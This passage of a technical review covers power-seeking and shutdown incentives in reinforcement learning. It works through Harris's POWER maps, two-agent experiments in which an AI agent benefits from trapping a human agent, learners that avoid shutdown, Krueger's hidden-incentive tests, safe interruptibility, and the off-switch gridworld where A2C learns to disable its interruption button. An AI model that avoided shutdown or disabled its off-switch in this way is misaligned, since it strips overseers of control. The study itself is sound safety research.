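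The reply answers the objection to the theorems, but the objection still applies to the short summary that many readers would take from the abstract. The original shutdown example has the fork and the standby version doesn't, yet the informal description "the agent can be switched off" fits both. Computing a few small cases is an easy way to check whether a one-sentence version of a theorem is still true.

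### Harris's maps of POWER

The environments so far are small enough to analyze with pencil and paper. *Experiments in instrumental convergence*, a sequence of posts from 2022, describes computations in larger environments and discusses whether AIs would compete with people by default if they learned faster than people do. Harris, a co-founder of Gladstone AI, writes in the opening post that the results are "direct experimental evidence for the instrumental convergence thesis". According to a footnote, all the policies are optimal and were "learned via value iteration", for rewards drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1.

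The thesis, as Thorstad describes it in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, makes two claims, that power is useful to many agents and that they will therefore pursue it. No agent in these experiments learned from experience, so the computations can support only the first claim, and only in the environments Harris chose.

Even some of the results about usefulness could have been worked out in advance. The simplest environment is a 3×3 grid on which the agent can move in four directions or stay put, and POWER is higher in the centre than in a corner. For an agent that counts only the next reward, POWER is the expected maximum of $n$ uniform draws, or $n/(n+1)$, where $n$ is the number of cells it could occupy next. That gives 5/6 in the centre, 4/5 at an edge and 3/4 in a corner.

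The next environment is a maze with 31 cells. At $\gamma = 0.01$, Harris found that POWER was highest at junctions, lower in corridors and lowest at dead ends. Cells of the same kind had roughly equal values. The formula predicts 4/5 at a three-way junction, 3/4 in a corridor and 2/3 at a dead end. The result therefore follows from known mathematics, though it is a decent test of the code.

The results for patient agents go further. As Harris raised the discount factor from 0.01 to 0.99, the highest POWER values moved from the many local junctions to a few cells near the middle of the maze. He compared two junctions with the same number of exits. The agent needs at least 10 steps to reach the far corner from one, but can reach any cell within 7 steps from the other, more central junction. A short-sighted agent has about equal POWER at both, while a far-sighted agent has more at the central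 one. The same shift appeared on an irregular grid of 220 cells.

The direction of this shift is unsurprising. A patient agent can walk to the best cell from anywhere, so its starting point matters only through the rewards it misses on the way. But the computation also ranks the cells of an irregular maze, which none of the theorems above does.

Proposition 5.5 of Turner and colleagues shows that if two states can reach each other in one step and rewards lie between 0 and 1, their POWER differs by at most $1 - \gamma$. At $\gamma = 0.99$, neighbouring cells therefore differ by at most 0.01, and the central junction, which is within 7 steps of every cell, leads any of them by at most 0.07. Harris's finding that POWER becomes "concentrated" in the central cells is thus about rank, though the word could suggest that those cells are far more valuable than the rest. The proof also corrects the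 impression given by the animation of the whole sweep, where small differences can look large because the colours run from the lowest to the highest value within each frame.

In Harris's grids, POWER never decreases as the planning horizon grows, because the agent can stay on any cell and so never has to leave a good reward for worse ones. Harris also says that POWER always increases with the planning horizon, but this is false for an agent that must choose between two next states which both lead to the same dead end. That agent's POWER is $\tfrac{2}{3}(1-\gamma) + \tfrac{1}{2}\gamma$, which falls from 2/3 to 1/2 as the discount factor $\gamma$ rises from 0 to 1.

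### Two agents in one maze

Harris and simonsdsuo (2022), in *Instrumental convergence*, put two agents in the maze. Agent H stands for a human and Agent A for a powerful AI. They first compute optimal policies for H against an A that moves at random. They then freeze those policies and compute A's best response to each, to represent an AI that learns much faster than people do. Each agent's POWER is its normalised future value when these policies run together, averaged over both agents' reward functions.

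The two reward functions are statistically independent, so neither agent has any built-in reason to help or hinder the other. Harris and simonsdsuo computed both agents' POWER for every pair of positions, and the correlation between the two sets of values came out negative in all four versions of the maze:

| | $\gamma = 0.1$ | $\gamma = 0.99$ |
|---|---|---|
| Agents may share a cell | −0.54 | −0.32 |
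| Agents may not share a cell | −0.45 | −0.45 |

Positions that are good for one agent therefore tend to be bad for the other, which the paper calls instrumental misalignment by default. In the limiting case where both agents have the same reward function, a position's value to one agent has a perfect positive correlation with its value to the other.

No theorem from the single-agent papers covers this set-up, so the computation provides new information. The negative numbers are harder to interpret. For short-sighted agents that may share a cell, H's POWER from the same position is 0.680 when A stands in a corridor and 0.653 when A stands at a junction. Harris and simonsdsuo read this as H placing value on positions that limit A's options.

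The correlation may come from H's uncertainty about A more than from any contest over space. In these experiments each reward belongs to a pair of positions, so H's next reward depends on where both agents go. H chose its policy without knowing where A would move, so it could only compare averages over A's possible moves. A has three possible moves in the corridor and four at the junction. An average of four rewards varies less than an average of three, so H gains less by choosing well when A is at the junction. If H has four moves and counts only the next reward, this effect alone gives a POWER of about 0.67 with A in the corridor and 0.65 with A at the junction, close to the reported values. A can anticipate H's fixed policy, so it doesn't face the same uncertainty, which fits the finding that A's POWER hardly depends on where H is. Giving each agent rewards that depend only on its own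 cell would test this explanation directly.

When the agents are patient and may not share a cell, their interaction looks more like a contest. A has its highest POWER where it can trap H in a dead-end corridor at the upper right of the maze, and H has unusually low POWER in the cells where A could trap it. The pattern appeared fairly abruptly somewhere above $\gamma = 0.9$. Nobody had proved the pattern beforehand, and it surprised Harris and simonsdsuo, who worked out the mechanism by looking at the map cell by cell.

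A high POWER in those positions means that the option of trapping H is useful to A, averaged over A's possible goals. It doesn't mean that A usually traps H. In a comment on the first post, Harris says that A does better in this case by keeping its own options open than by standing at the mouth of the corridor.

The two-agent results also have less support from independent calculation than the single-agent ones, and a coding error would be harder to notice. Harris and simonsdsuo's printed formula for H's POWER subtracts A's reward for the current state when it should subtract H's. This is probably a misprint, but if the code contained the same error, the averages wouldn't show it, because both rewards average 1/2.

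Harris and simonsdsuo describe a handful of the hundreds of experiments they ran, call their conclusions anecdotal, and mention that early tests gave noticeably different results when H planned against a deterministic A instead of a random one. They regard the findings as existence proofs, which seems right. The corridor shows that an option to confine another agent can be useful to an agent with unrelated goals. How often that happens in other mazes, or with other reward distributions, is still unknown.

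Gladstone AI later released the software, a Python package called POWERplay, so that others could reproduce the published figures and define their own environments. Harris proposes an experiment that follows optimal agents and records the POWER of each state they visit. He expects POWER to rise while an agent gathers options and fall once it commits to its goal. In the original shutdown example, POWER can only fall. For a patient agent, it drops from nearly 3/4 at start to 2/3 at h and 1/2 at A. In the maze, a short-sighted agent that leaves a dead end gains POWER on its way to a junction, so at least the expected rise is possible there.

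## When a learning agent reaches the optimal policy

A planner starts with the transitions and rewards, while a learning agent has only its own experience. One simple algorithm, Q-learning, provably reaches the same answer as the planner. Christopher Watkins introduced it in his 1989 thesis, and *Q-Learning* (Watkins and Dayan, 1992) contains the full proof.

### Q-learning as planning from experience

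The agent keeps a table with an estimate $Q(s,a)$ for every state and action. Each time it takes action $a$ in state $s$, receives reward $r$ and arrives in state $s'$, it corrects one entry:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{b} Q(s',b)\right]$$

The learning rate $\alpha$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how far the entry moves towards the new estimate in brackets. That estimate is the Bellman update from value iteration, except that it uses the one next state the agent observed instead of averaging over all possible next states. In a deterministic environment such as the shutdown example, a learning rate of 1 makes each step an exact Bellman update of a single entry. If transitions are random, a lower rate averages over lucky and unlucky outcomes.

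Watkins and Dayan prove that the estimates converge to the optimal action values, with probability 1, under these conditions:

- The environment is an MDP with finitely many states and actions, bounded rewards and $\gamma$ below 1, and the agent can see which state it is in.
- The agent stores its estimates in a look-up table.
- It tries every action in every state infinitely often.
- For each entry, the successive learning rates add up to infinity, while their squares add up to a finite number.

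Learning rates of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on meet the last condition. Their sum is large enough to overcome any initial guess, but they shrink fast enough for the noise to fade.

In the shutdown example, an agent that accepts shutdown can never leave O, so meeting the third condition requires returning it to the start after each attempt, or episode. The agent doesn't have to act well while it learns. The update uses the best next action, whatever the agent actually does next, so the agent could choose by coin toss forever and still learn the optimal values. Singh et al. class Q-learning as off-policy for this reason, and contrast it with on-policy algorithms, which learn only from the policy they follow.

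Watkins and Dayan's proof shows how close this kind of learning is to planning. They imagine writing each step of experience on a card and stacking the cards in order. To simulate an action in some state, a player searches down from the top for a card with that state and action. The player uses the card with probability equal to the learning rate, and otherwise keeps looking. If the player uses the card, they receive its reward, move to its next state, and continue with the cards below it. If the search reaches the bottom, the game ends and the player receives the agent's initial guess at the value of that action. This game is itself a small decision process, and the agent's current table contains exactly its optimal action values. As the deck grows, the game becomes more like the real environment, and its optimal values approach the real ones.

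A tabular Q-learner is always an exact planner for a rough model built from its own experience, but it can be extremely slow. At O, with $\gamma = 0.9$, value iteration removes 90% of the initial error in 22 sweeps. To achieve the same reduction, Q-learning with rates of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on needs about 15 billion updates of the same entry, while a constant rate of 0.5 needs only 45. The constant rate violates the condition on squared learning rates, but this does no harm where nothing is random.

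Suppose a researcher trains a tabular Q-learner on the original shutdown example for long enough and reports that it learned to avoid shutdown. Exact planning already gives values of 5.85 for avoiding shutdown and 5.40 for accepting it, and the convergence theorem guarantees that the learner's estimates approach these values. The training run adds a check on the code and a measurement of how long learning took. The theorem had already established that the incentive is, in the terms of Krueger and colleagues, revealed to this learner.

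Training is more informative when the conditions fail. Real runs are finite, and an agent may explore too little to find the optimal policy. It may use a neural network instead of a table, or see only part of the state. Other algorithms adjust the policy directly and can get stuck at a local optimum.

### An incentive at the end of a chain

Stretch the shutdown example so that the agent reaches B only by making $k$ correct choices in a row, of which avoiding shutdown is the first. Every state along the way offers two actions. The correct one leads onwards and the wrong one leads to A for good. The agent earns nothing on the way, then 0.5 per step in O, 0.4 in A or 0.9 in B, with $\gamma = 0.99$. Avoiding shutdown is optimal when

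$$\gamma^{k-1} R(B) > R(O)$$

At $k = 5$ the left side is 0.86 and the right side 0.5. Avoiding remains optimal for chains of up to 59 choices.

A Q-learner with ε-greedy exploration, the most common kind, acts at random with probability $\varepsilon$ and otherwise takes the action with the highest estimated value. Once it has learned the values of O and A but has never reached B, accepting shutdown has the higher estimate. If it avoids shutdown anyway, going straight to A has the higher estimate, because reaching A later is worth slightly less. The greedy choice is therefore wrong at every step, and the agent chooses correctly only when it explores and happens to pick the right one of two actions, which has probability $\varepsilon/2$. It reaches B with probability $(\varepsilon/2)^k$ per episode. For $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $k = 5$, that is about once in 3.2 million episodes.

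The agent has to reach B more than once, because it learns what B is worth only after it has updated the choice that led there. It credits that choice on the second visit and earlier ones on further visits. With a learning rate of 1 and no replay of old experience, this takes about 6.6 million episodes in total, on average.

A researcher who stops after 100,000 episodes has about a 3% chance of seeing the agent reach B at all. In nearly all her runs the agent would accept shutdown, although the incentive to avoid it is present throughout. It is also revealed, since the convergence theorem still applies. The agent just doesn't pursue it in any run of that length. (A few runs might succeed by luck at the very beginning. If all the estimates start out equal and the agent breaks ties at random, it reaches B in one of every 32 such episodes.)

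The size of the obstacle depends heavily on how the agent explores. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, give a limit for R-MAX, an algorithm that treats every untried action as if it led to the highest possible reward. In a deterministic environment, R-MAX needs at most one episode per state-action pair to find an optimal policy. The table compares this limit with the average number of episodes before a randomly exploring agent first reaches B.

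| Correct choices needed | ε-greedy, ε = 0.1 | Entirely random actions | R-MAX, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 400 | 4 | 10 |
| 5 | 3.2 million | 32 | 16 |
| 10 | 10 trillion | 1,024 | 26 |
| 20 | $10^{26}$ | 1 million | 46 |

Systematic exploration also avoids the exponential growth when transitions are random. According to the survey *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the best possible tabular learning algorithm needs about $SAH^3/\tau^2$ samples in the worst case, ignoring logarithmic factors. Here $S$ and $A$ are the numbers of states and actions, $H$ is the length of an episode, and $\tau$ is the shortfall in score that the researcher will tolerate.

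### Shared parameters, hidden states and local optima

Most trained agents face too many states to store their estimates in a table, so they use function approximation. A shared set of parameters, such as the weights of a neural network, produces all the estimates. Updating the estimate for one state then changes the estimates for others, and the convergence theorem no longer applies.

Gopalan and Thoppe (2022), in *Demystifying Approximate Value-based RL with ε-greedy Exploration*, show that a learning agent can fail to reach the optimal policy even with only two states and two actions. They train a variant of the deep Q-network (DQN), an algorithm that became known in 2015 for learning Atari games. They replace the neural network with a two-parameter linear function that can represent the optimal action values exactly, and they start the agent close to the optimal policy. Of three runs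 from this starting point, one converged to the optimal policy, one settled on a worse policy, and one kept switching between two worse policies.

The trouble comes from a feedback loop: the agent's estimates determine which actions it prefers, and its preferences determine which states and actions it collects data on. When a preference flips, the data and the direction of the parameter updates change abruptly. Gopalan and Thoppe prove, for closely related algorithms, that this process can get trapped at suboptimal policies and that more data does not remove the traps. They find no such traps when the estimates are stored in a table. A researcher who ran the training once could have reported any of the three results, even though she could solve the environment by hand.

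In a related result, *Deep Q-Learning* (2020) concludes that training a network converges to a local minimum of an average error, taken only over the states and actions that the agent keeps visiting. An agent that has settled on accepting shutdown may therefore have good estimates for O and poor ones for states it rarely visits.

Partial observability changes the problem. Suppose that, in the chain with five choices, the four states after the first choice look identical to the agent, and the correct actions there are left, right, left and right. An agent without memory must use the same probabilities in all four. Its chance of getting through is at most 1/16, so avoiding shutdown yields a long-run average reward of at most 0.43 per step, compared with 0.5 in O. The best policy for this agent is therefore to accept shutdown. A planner that assumes full observability would return a policy that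 avoids shutdown, because it solves a different problem. If the agent could count its steps, its best policy would also be to avoid shutdown.

Policy-gradient methods, such as proximal policy optimization (PPO), can get stuck in local optima. They directly adjust the probabilities of actions in whatever direction seems to raise the average return. In the same chain, with full observability, an agent that still picks at random after the first choice scores 0.5 if it accepts shutdown and 0.42 if it avoids it, so training makes avoiding rarer. Avoiding becomes the better option once the agent gets each later choice right about 69% of the time, but it can practise those choices only in episodes where it avoids shutdown. A policy that always accepts shutdown, and would choose poorly if it didn't, is a local optimum because no small change improves its return. Whether the agent ends up there depends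 on whether it learns to accept shutdown faster than it learns to make the later choices well.

### Retargetability

The theorems of Turner and colleagues assume optimal policies, so they do not cover a learner that fails in one of these ways. Turner and Tadepalli replace optimality with a weaker condition. They consider any decision procedure that takes a reward function (or some other parameter) as input and produces an outcome, possibly at random. Let X and Y be two sets of outcomes, such as X = {O} and Y = {A, B}. The procedure is $n$-retargetable from X to Y if every reward function that makes X likelier than Y can be rearranged into $n$ distinct reward functions that make Y likelier than X, and no two of the original reward functions share any of these rearranged ones.

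The theorem then follows by counting. Each reward function that favours X has $n$ partners of its own that favour Y, so among all the rearrangements of any reward function, at least $n$ times as many favour Y as favour X. This settles a question that Turner and colleagues had left open, whether more swaps mean a stronger tendency. In the original shutdown example, an agent that maximises average reward is 2-retargetable because O can swap rewards with either A or B, which fits the earlier count of 80 rearrangements to 40.

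The proof does not require the agent to be good at getting reward. Turner and Tadepalli show that the same tendency holds for agents that choose at random among all outcomes above some threshold, and even for agents that seek the lowest reward. It does not hold for a procedure that picks the same outcome whatever the input.

They also prove that one simple learner is retargetable. The learner faces a bandit, an environment where it repeatedly chooses among the same options, in this case five arms with fixed rewards. It has 100 trials, explores with probability $\varepsilon$ on each, and then commits to the arm with the highest estimated reward. The chance that it never tries the best arm is at most $(1-\varepsilon/4)^{100}$, or 8% at $\varepsilon = 0.1$. The learner can therefore miss the optimum, but it is still 4-retargetable from one arm to the other four.

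Every arm of a bandit is one step away, but in the chain with five choices a learner may never reach B. The rewards 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9 can be assigned to O, A and B in six ways. An optimal agent avoids shutdown in four of the six, or twice as often as it accepts it. A learner that never reaches B but otherwise chooses well compares only O with A, so it avoids shutdown in three. Poor exploration has removed the tendency to avoid shutdown, even though the environment and the reward functions are unchanged.

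Turner and Tadepalli make the same point with Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player collects items in a temple full of traps and rewards are rare. They imagine rewarding the agent at the end for the items it holds. DQN does not explore well enough to leave the first room, so changing the value of items elsewhere cannot make it leave. An algorithm that can explore a few rooms might stay in the first room for the key if the key is worth more than a sword further on. Swapping the two values would then make it leave for the sword. Go-Explore, which mastered the game, can probably reach far more of the level, so they expect it to be even more retargetable.

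Turner and Tadepalli base this argument on other researchers' measurements of the two algorithms' abilities. They did not train either algorithm on rearranged rewards, and they call their analysis of the game semi-formal. They present their broader claim, that more capable learning algorithms tend to be more retargetable, as speculation. They also conjecture that, under mild conditions, a procedure that converges to a retargetable one shows the same tendency after some finite time. For the ε-greedy learner in the chain, that time could be millions of episodes. Testing whether a particular learner is retargetable in a particular environment would generally require training it on many rearranged reward functions.

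### The effective horizon

Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan measured how often standard algorithms find the optimal policy in environments where it can be computed. They assembled 155 deterministic MDPs, consisting of 67 Atari games, 55 levels from the Procgen collection of video games and 33 grid worlds. Episodes lasted 10 to 200 steps. To solve each MDP exactly, they used a program to enumerate all its states, which numbered up to tens of millions. They then trained PPO and DQN on each environment for five million steps.

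PPO found an optimal policy in 95 environments and DQN in 117. Neither found one in 36 environments. These results come from two algorithms from the 2010s run on a fixed budget, so they are weak evidence about the failure rate of current systems. They do show that learned policies often fall short of optimal outside specially constructed examples.

What best separated success from failure was an odd property. Suppose the agent works out how good each action would be if it acted entirely at random from then on, and picks the best. Laidlaw and colleagues found that this is optimal in about two-thirds of the environments, and PPO did much better in those:

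| Is it optimal to pick the best action assuming random play afterwards? | PPO found an optimal policy | PPO did not |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 80 | 24 |
| No | 15 | 36 |

The chain with five choices lacks the property, since avoiding shutdown and then acting at random scores 0.42 against 0.5 for accepting.

To grade the environments that lack it, they introduce an algorithm called Greedy Over Random Policy (GORP). At each step it tries every sequence of $d$ actions, completes each one $m$ times with random actions, and commits to the first action of the sequence with the best average. The effective horizon is the smallest possible value of

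$$d + \log_A m$$

where $A$ is the number of actions and $m$ is just large enough, for the given $d$, to find an optimal policy at least half the time. GORP then needs $T^2A^H$ steps, where $H$ is the effective horizon and $T$ the length of an episode. If only one sequence of actions earns any reward, $H$ is about as large as $T$. If every correct action earns a reward, $H$ hardly depends on $T$.

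Predictions from the effective horizon had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the number of steps PPO needed and 0.74 with the number DQN needed. PPO's and DQN's training times correlated with each other at 0.77, so predictions computed from the environment tracked one algorithm's training time about as well as the other algorithm's did. The limit for R-MAX had a correlation of only 0.26 with PPO's training time and 0.31 with DQN's, presumably because PPO and DQN do not explore systematically.

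The effective horizon doesn't capture every obstacle. It is only 4 for the five-choice chain, and GORP would have an even chance of solving the chain within about 80 episodes, but the ε-greedy learner needs millions. GORP keeps trying every option, including those that look bad, while the ε-greedy learner explores around a policy that already accepts shutdown.

Reward shaping, which adds rewards to guide learning, clearly shows the difference between planning and training. One standard form provably leaves the optimal policy unchanged, so a planner gives the same answer with or without it, but training time can change a great deal. Laidlaw and colleagues tested 77 shaped versions of their grid worlds and report that the effective horizon accurately predicts the change in training time. However, the correlations are modest, at 0.48 for PPO and 0.35 for DQN, and an older measure did better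 for DQN, at 0.70.

In a follow-up, *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments*, Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues (2023) made the same 155 environments random by giving each action a 25% chance of being replaced by the previous one. They report that PPO solved 96 environments and DQN solved 76. GORP solved only 26, because it follows a fixed sequence of actions and cannot adjust to random outcomes. A version of GORP that uses neural networks to generalise between states solved 69. It solved 85% of the environments that both PPO and DQN solved, and none where both failed.

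In *On the Limits of Tabular Hardness Metrics for Deep RL*, Conserva, Sasso and Rauber (2025) cast doubt on how far such measures apply to deep RL. They trained DQN on variants of four games, showing it the state as either a list of numbers or a picture. In the games with fewer than 100 states, a tabular Q-learner clearly outperformed DQN, which never found the optimal policy in a frozen-lake game when it had only pictures. DQN did better than the tabular Q-learner in the games with millions of states.

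Conserva and colleagues then tried to predict DQN's losses during training from the effective horizon, two other measures of difficulty, the game, and the type of input (a list of numbers or a picture). A single linear model explained 9% of the variation. Separate models for each type of input explained about 60% for lists and 30% for pictures. This does not directly contradict the earlier correlations, because they used far fewer kinds of environment and predicted accumulated losses instead of the time to reach an optimum. But the picture and the list describe the same MDP, so a planner computes one optimal policy for both, while a DQN agent can learn well from one and badly from the other.

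## Learning algorithms that respond differently to the same incentive

A learner that never reaches B in the long chain lacks experience, and better exploration would fix that. But learning algorithms can also learn different behaviour after thorough training, even with only two actions to choose from, because they don't all optimise the same quantity. Krueger and colleagues built two tiny environments to test which algorithms respond to an incentive that the designer meant to hide.

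### Cooperating with a future self

Their reinforcement-learning test is based on the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, although both would gain if both cooperated. In the test, a single agent plays every round against its own previous move. These are its rewards:

| Previous move | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
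| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

In either row, cooperating now lowers the reward by 1/2. In either column, having cooperated last time raises it by 1. The two effects add up without interacting, so a planner can judge each move on its own. Cooperating once changes the discounted score by

$$-\tfrac{1}{2} + \gamma$$

which is positive only when $\gamma$ exceeds 1/2. Above that threshold the optimal agent always cooperates and collects 0 per step. Below it, the optimal agent always defects and collects −1/2 per step.

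Krueger and colleagues set $\gamma = 0$, so the agent should value only immediate reward. They wanted a short-sighted agent because it gains nothing by changing the conditions it will face later, so short-sightedness looks like a simple way to stop a recommendation system from driving away users who are hard to predict. An algorithm passes the test if it consistently defects, as the planner does at $\gamma = 0$, and fails if it cooperates more often than it defects.

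The agent can't observe its previous move, so its whole policy is one number, the probability of defecting. The baseline learner adjusts this number with REINFORCE, an early policy-gradient method. It passed the test and almost never learned to cooperate.

Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training (PBT), nominally to tune the learning rate. PBT trains many learners in parallel. After every interval of $T$ steps, it replaces the worst-scoring 20% with copies of the best-scoring 20%, including their parameters, and randomly perturbs settings such as the learning rate. Each learner's score was its reward on the last step of the interval. The reward table and discount factor stayed the same, but large populations with short intervals now often failed the test.

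Krueger and colleagues had expected interval length and population size to matter. Short intervals give PBT more chances to copy learners, and a large population is more likely to contain an unusually cooperative learner.

Their other test, for supervised learning, has the same structure. A predictor without any inputs forecasts two random numbers that both average zero, so the best forecast is 0 for each. But if its forecast for one of them exceeds 0.5, the other stops varying at the next step. A forecast just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the current squared error and removes the whole variance of the other number from the next one. Ordinary gradient descent ignored this opportunity, while PBT with large populations often took it. (The paper's introduction and its detailed description swap the labels of the two numbers, but the design is the same.)

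### Two routes to cooperation

Population-based training (PBT) compares learners after $T$ steps, by which time they have benefited from earlier cooperation. This longer time horizon could partly explain the failures, but it can't be the whole explanation, because PBT also produced cooperation at $T = 1$, when it compares learners after every step.

For that case, Krueger and colleagues suggest that PBT exploits a correlation. A learner that cooperates now probably cooperated a step ago as well, and its present reward is higher for that reason. They illustrate this with five learners that all cooperate until one of them, A1, switches to defecting. After each step, PBT overwrites the worst learner with the best. They follow the first two steps and say that the cycle repeats. Continuing by hand under the same rules, with no further learning or random changes, gives a clearer picture:

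| Step | Reward of A1 | Reward of A2 | Reward of the other three | Copying after the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | A2 becomes a defector |
| 2 | −1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | A1 copies A2, no change |
| 3 | −1/2 | −1/2 | 0 | A1 becomes a cooperator |
| 4 | −1 | −1/2 | 0 | A1 copies a cooperator, no change |
| 5 | 0 | −1/2 | 0 | A2 becomes a cooperator |

PBT copies a learner's policy but not its past actions. A2 gets a good reward at step 2 because it cooperated at step 1, before PBT turned it into a defector. A defector does well for one step, but then its previous defection lowers its score below the cooperators'. After five steps, all five policies cooperate again.

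To separate the two explanations, Krueger and colleagues ran algorithms that each have only one of the features. One control replaced PBT with an outer REINFORCE learner, which adjusts the parameters to raise the summed reward over the last $T$ steps. It has a longer horizon but doesn't copy learners, and it produced cooperation only when $T$ was greater than 1.

The other control was plain Q-learning at $\gamma = 0$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, with no outer loop. In 3 of 5 runs it kept cooperating 80 to 90% of the time.

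With $\gamma = 0$ and no view of the previous move, the agent's table holds only two numbers, the average reward after cooperating and the average reward after defecting. Defecting always gives 1/2 more reward, but the average for cooperating can still be higher because the agent mostly takes the two actions at different times. While cooperation is the preferred action, an ε-greedy agent cooperates 95% of the time, and the average reward is −0.05 for cooperating and 0.45 for defecting. While defection is preferred, the averages are −0.95 and −0.45. Most cooperative moves therefore fall in the period when both actions earn more, and most defections fall in the period when both earn less. If the two periods are equally long, the pooled averages are about −0.10 for cooperating and −0.41 for defecting, which is an example of Simpson's paradox.

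We can extend this calculation by ignoring the few steps right after each switch. If cooperation has been the preferred action for less than about 6% of the run, defection looks better and takes over. Above 6%, cooperation looks better until its share reaches about 94%, where the two averages are equal at −0.05. The agent then cooperates in 89% of its moves. Krueger and colleagues report that both estimates hovered near −0.07 in the cooperating runs, while in the other runs they settled near −0.92 for cooperating and −0.45 for defecting. The rough calculation fits these results well.

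It also suggests why the result depended on how the runs began. Krueger and colleagues fixed the initial "previous move" as cooperation and gave the agent an artificial first memory of defecting and receiving −1/2. Without such a start, the agent always learned to defect, and even with it only 10 of 30 runs ended in cooperation. Those runs stayed cooperative when extended from 3,000 to 50,000 steps, though nobody has proved that they would stay so forever. The experiment shows that a learner with a discount factor of zero can end up behaving like a patient one, but Q-learning doesn't usually do so in this environment.

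The trap would disappear if the agent could see its previous move. Its table would then have a separate entry for each of the four rewards, and defecting would have the higher entry in both rows.

### Swapping contexts

Krueger and colleagues propose a remedy called context swapping, which runs $N$ learners in $N$ copies of the environment and moves every learner to the next copy at each step. A learner that cooperates still loses 1/2, but the reward of 1 goes to whichever learner arrives next. If $N$ is larger than the interval $T$, no learner returns to the same copy before PBT compares scores, so cooperating raises a rival's score instead of the learner's own.

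In both unit tests, swapping brought the unwanted behaviour down to nearly the baseline level. The main exception was a small population of 10 learners with a very short interval ($T = 1$), where up to 20% of moves were still cooperative. Swapping also stopped Q-learning from settling on cooperation in every run.

The remedy failed in a larger environment, a simulated news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. A small neural network predicts which type of article the current user will click, and the site uses those predictions to choose the top article. The user's type then becomes more common among visitors if it likes the top article, and its interest in that type of article grows. The audience therefore drifts under any learning algorithm, usually until only one type of user remains. The experiment tests whether PBT makes the drift faster or larger.

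Over 20 trials, each with 20 learners and an interval of 10 steps, PBT raised accuracy faster, changed the audience and its interests faster, and changed interests more overall. More accurate predictors might cause more drift without exploiting the incentive, so Krueger and colleagues also compared learners at equal accuracy. PBT was associated with more drift above 60% accuracy and less drift below it, which they take to mean that only fairly strong learners can exploit the incentive.

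Adding context swapping to PBT did not notably change the drift, and without PBT it mainly slowed learning. In the prisoner's dilemma, the copies of the environment differ only in the last move. The news sites start with identical audiences, but these diverge, so a learner that moves to another site may need to make different predictions. Krueger and colleagues think this makes swapping unsuitable for the news environment.

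The failure also weakens the case that the incentive caused the extra drift on the news site. In the unit tests, cooperation vanished when swapping removed its benefit, which is good evidence that the benefit had caused it. There is no such evidence for the news site. Swapping may have failed to hide the incentive there, or some of the extra drift may have had another cause.

### Interruptions and the agent's own policy

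A supervisor who sometimes overrides an agent creates a similar problem. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person has to shut the robot down and carry it inside. A robot that treats these interventions as part of its task has more reason to stay indoors, although its designers wanted it to fetch boxes.

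Their solution treats an interruption as a temporary change to the agent's policy. Pressing the red button makes the agent follow a prescribed interruption policy but doesn't change the environment's transitions. Roughly, an agent is safely interruptible if its own policy still approaches the policy that would be optimal if nobody ever interrupted it again.

An exact planner can satisfy or violate this definition, depending on whether it accounts for interruptions. Orseau and Armstrong give an example with two states and a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.5$. In one state, the agent can stay put for a reward of 0.9 per step. It can also earn 1 per step on a route through the other state, where an interruption may force it to take an action that gives no reward. Without interruptions, the route is worth 2 and staying put is worth 1.8. If an interruption occurs in the other state at least half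 the time, the route is worth less than 1.75. A planner that accounts for interruptions therefore stays put, avoiding the only state where it can be interrupted, while a planner that ignores them takes the route.

Q-learning and Sarsa respond differently when a supervisor sometimes overrides the agent's actions. Q-learning updates its estimates as if the best next action will follow, even if the supervisor forces a different one. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible under conditions close to those of the usual convergence theorem. Sarsa, a related on-policy algorithm, replaces the maximum in Q-learning's update with $Q(s', a')$, where $a'$ is the next action the agent actually takes. If the supervisor often forces a poor action in some state, Sarsa's estimates for the actions leading there fall, and the agent learns to avoid that state. Sarsa is therefore not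 safely interruptible, but a simple modification makes it so.

The result for Q-learning requires that interruptions still let the agent explore. If the supervisor always intervened in some state, the agent could never try the alternatives there. The probability of an interruption can rise towards 1, but only slowly enough that the agent still takes every action infinitely often.

### The off-switch gridworld

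*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) tested this prediction with neural networks. In its off-switch environment, an agent walks through a small warehouse to a goal. Reaching the goal earns a reward of 50, each step subtracts 1, and an episode lasts at most 100 steps. The direct path crosses a tile where, half the time, an interruption holds the agent in place until the episode ends. A detour crosses a button that disables the interruption.

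*Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), which reuses the environment, gives the length of the direct path as 8 steps and the detour as 12. An agent that presses the button therefore scores $50 - 12 = 38$. An agent that doesn't press it scores 42 if it gets through and −100 if it gets stuck, which averages −29. A planner that includes the interruption in its transitions therefore calculates that pressing the button gains 67 points on average, while a planner that leaves the interruption out calculates that pressing it loses 4.

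Leike and colleagues trained A2C, an on-policy algorithm, and Rainbow, an off-policy extension of DQN, for a million steps each. They used 20 random seeds and discarded the worst quarter of the runs, because A2C's training tends to be unstable. A2C learned to press the button and Rainbow did not, as the theory predicted. Because the worst runs were discarded, this contrast describes training that went reasonably well.

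The result for Rainbow depended on a detail of the code, even with the same environment, reward and algorithm name. When the interruption occurs, the agent may have chosen to go left, but the environment replaces that action with "up", which leaves the agent where it is. Rainbow ignored the button only if it updated its estimate for the executed action, "up", and Leike and colleagues had to change their implementation slightly to make it do this. If the program records "left" and then no movement, the estimated value of going left on that tile falls, and the learner treats the interruption as part of the environment. If it records "up", the estimate for going left comes only from the times when the agent actually went left.

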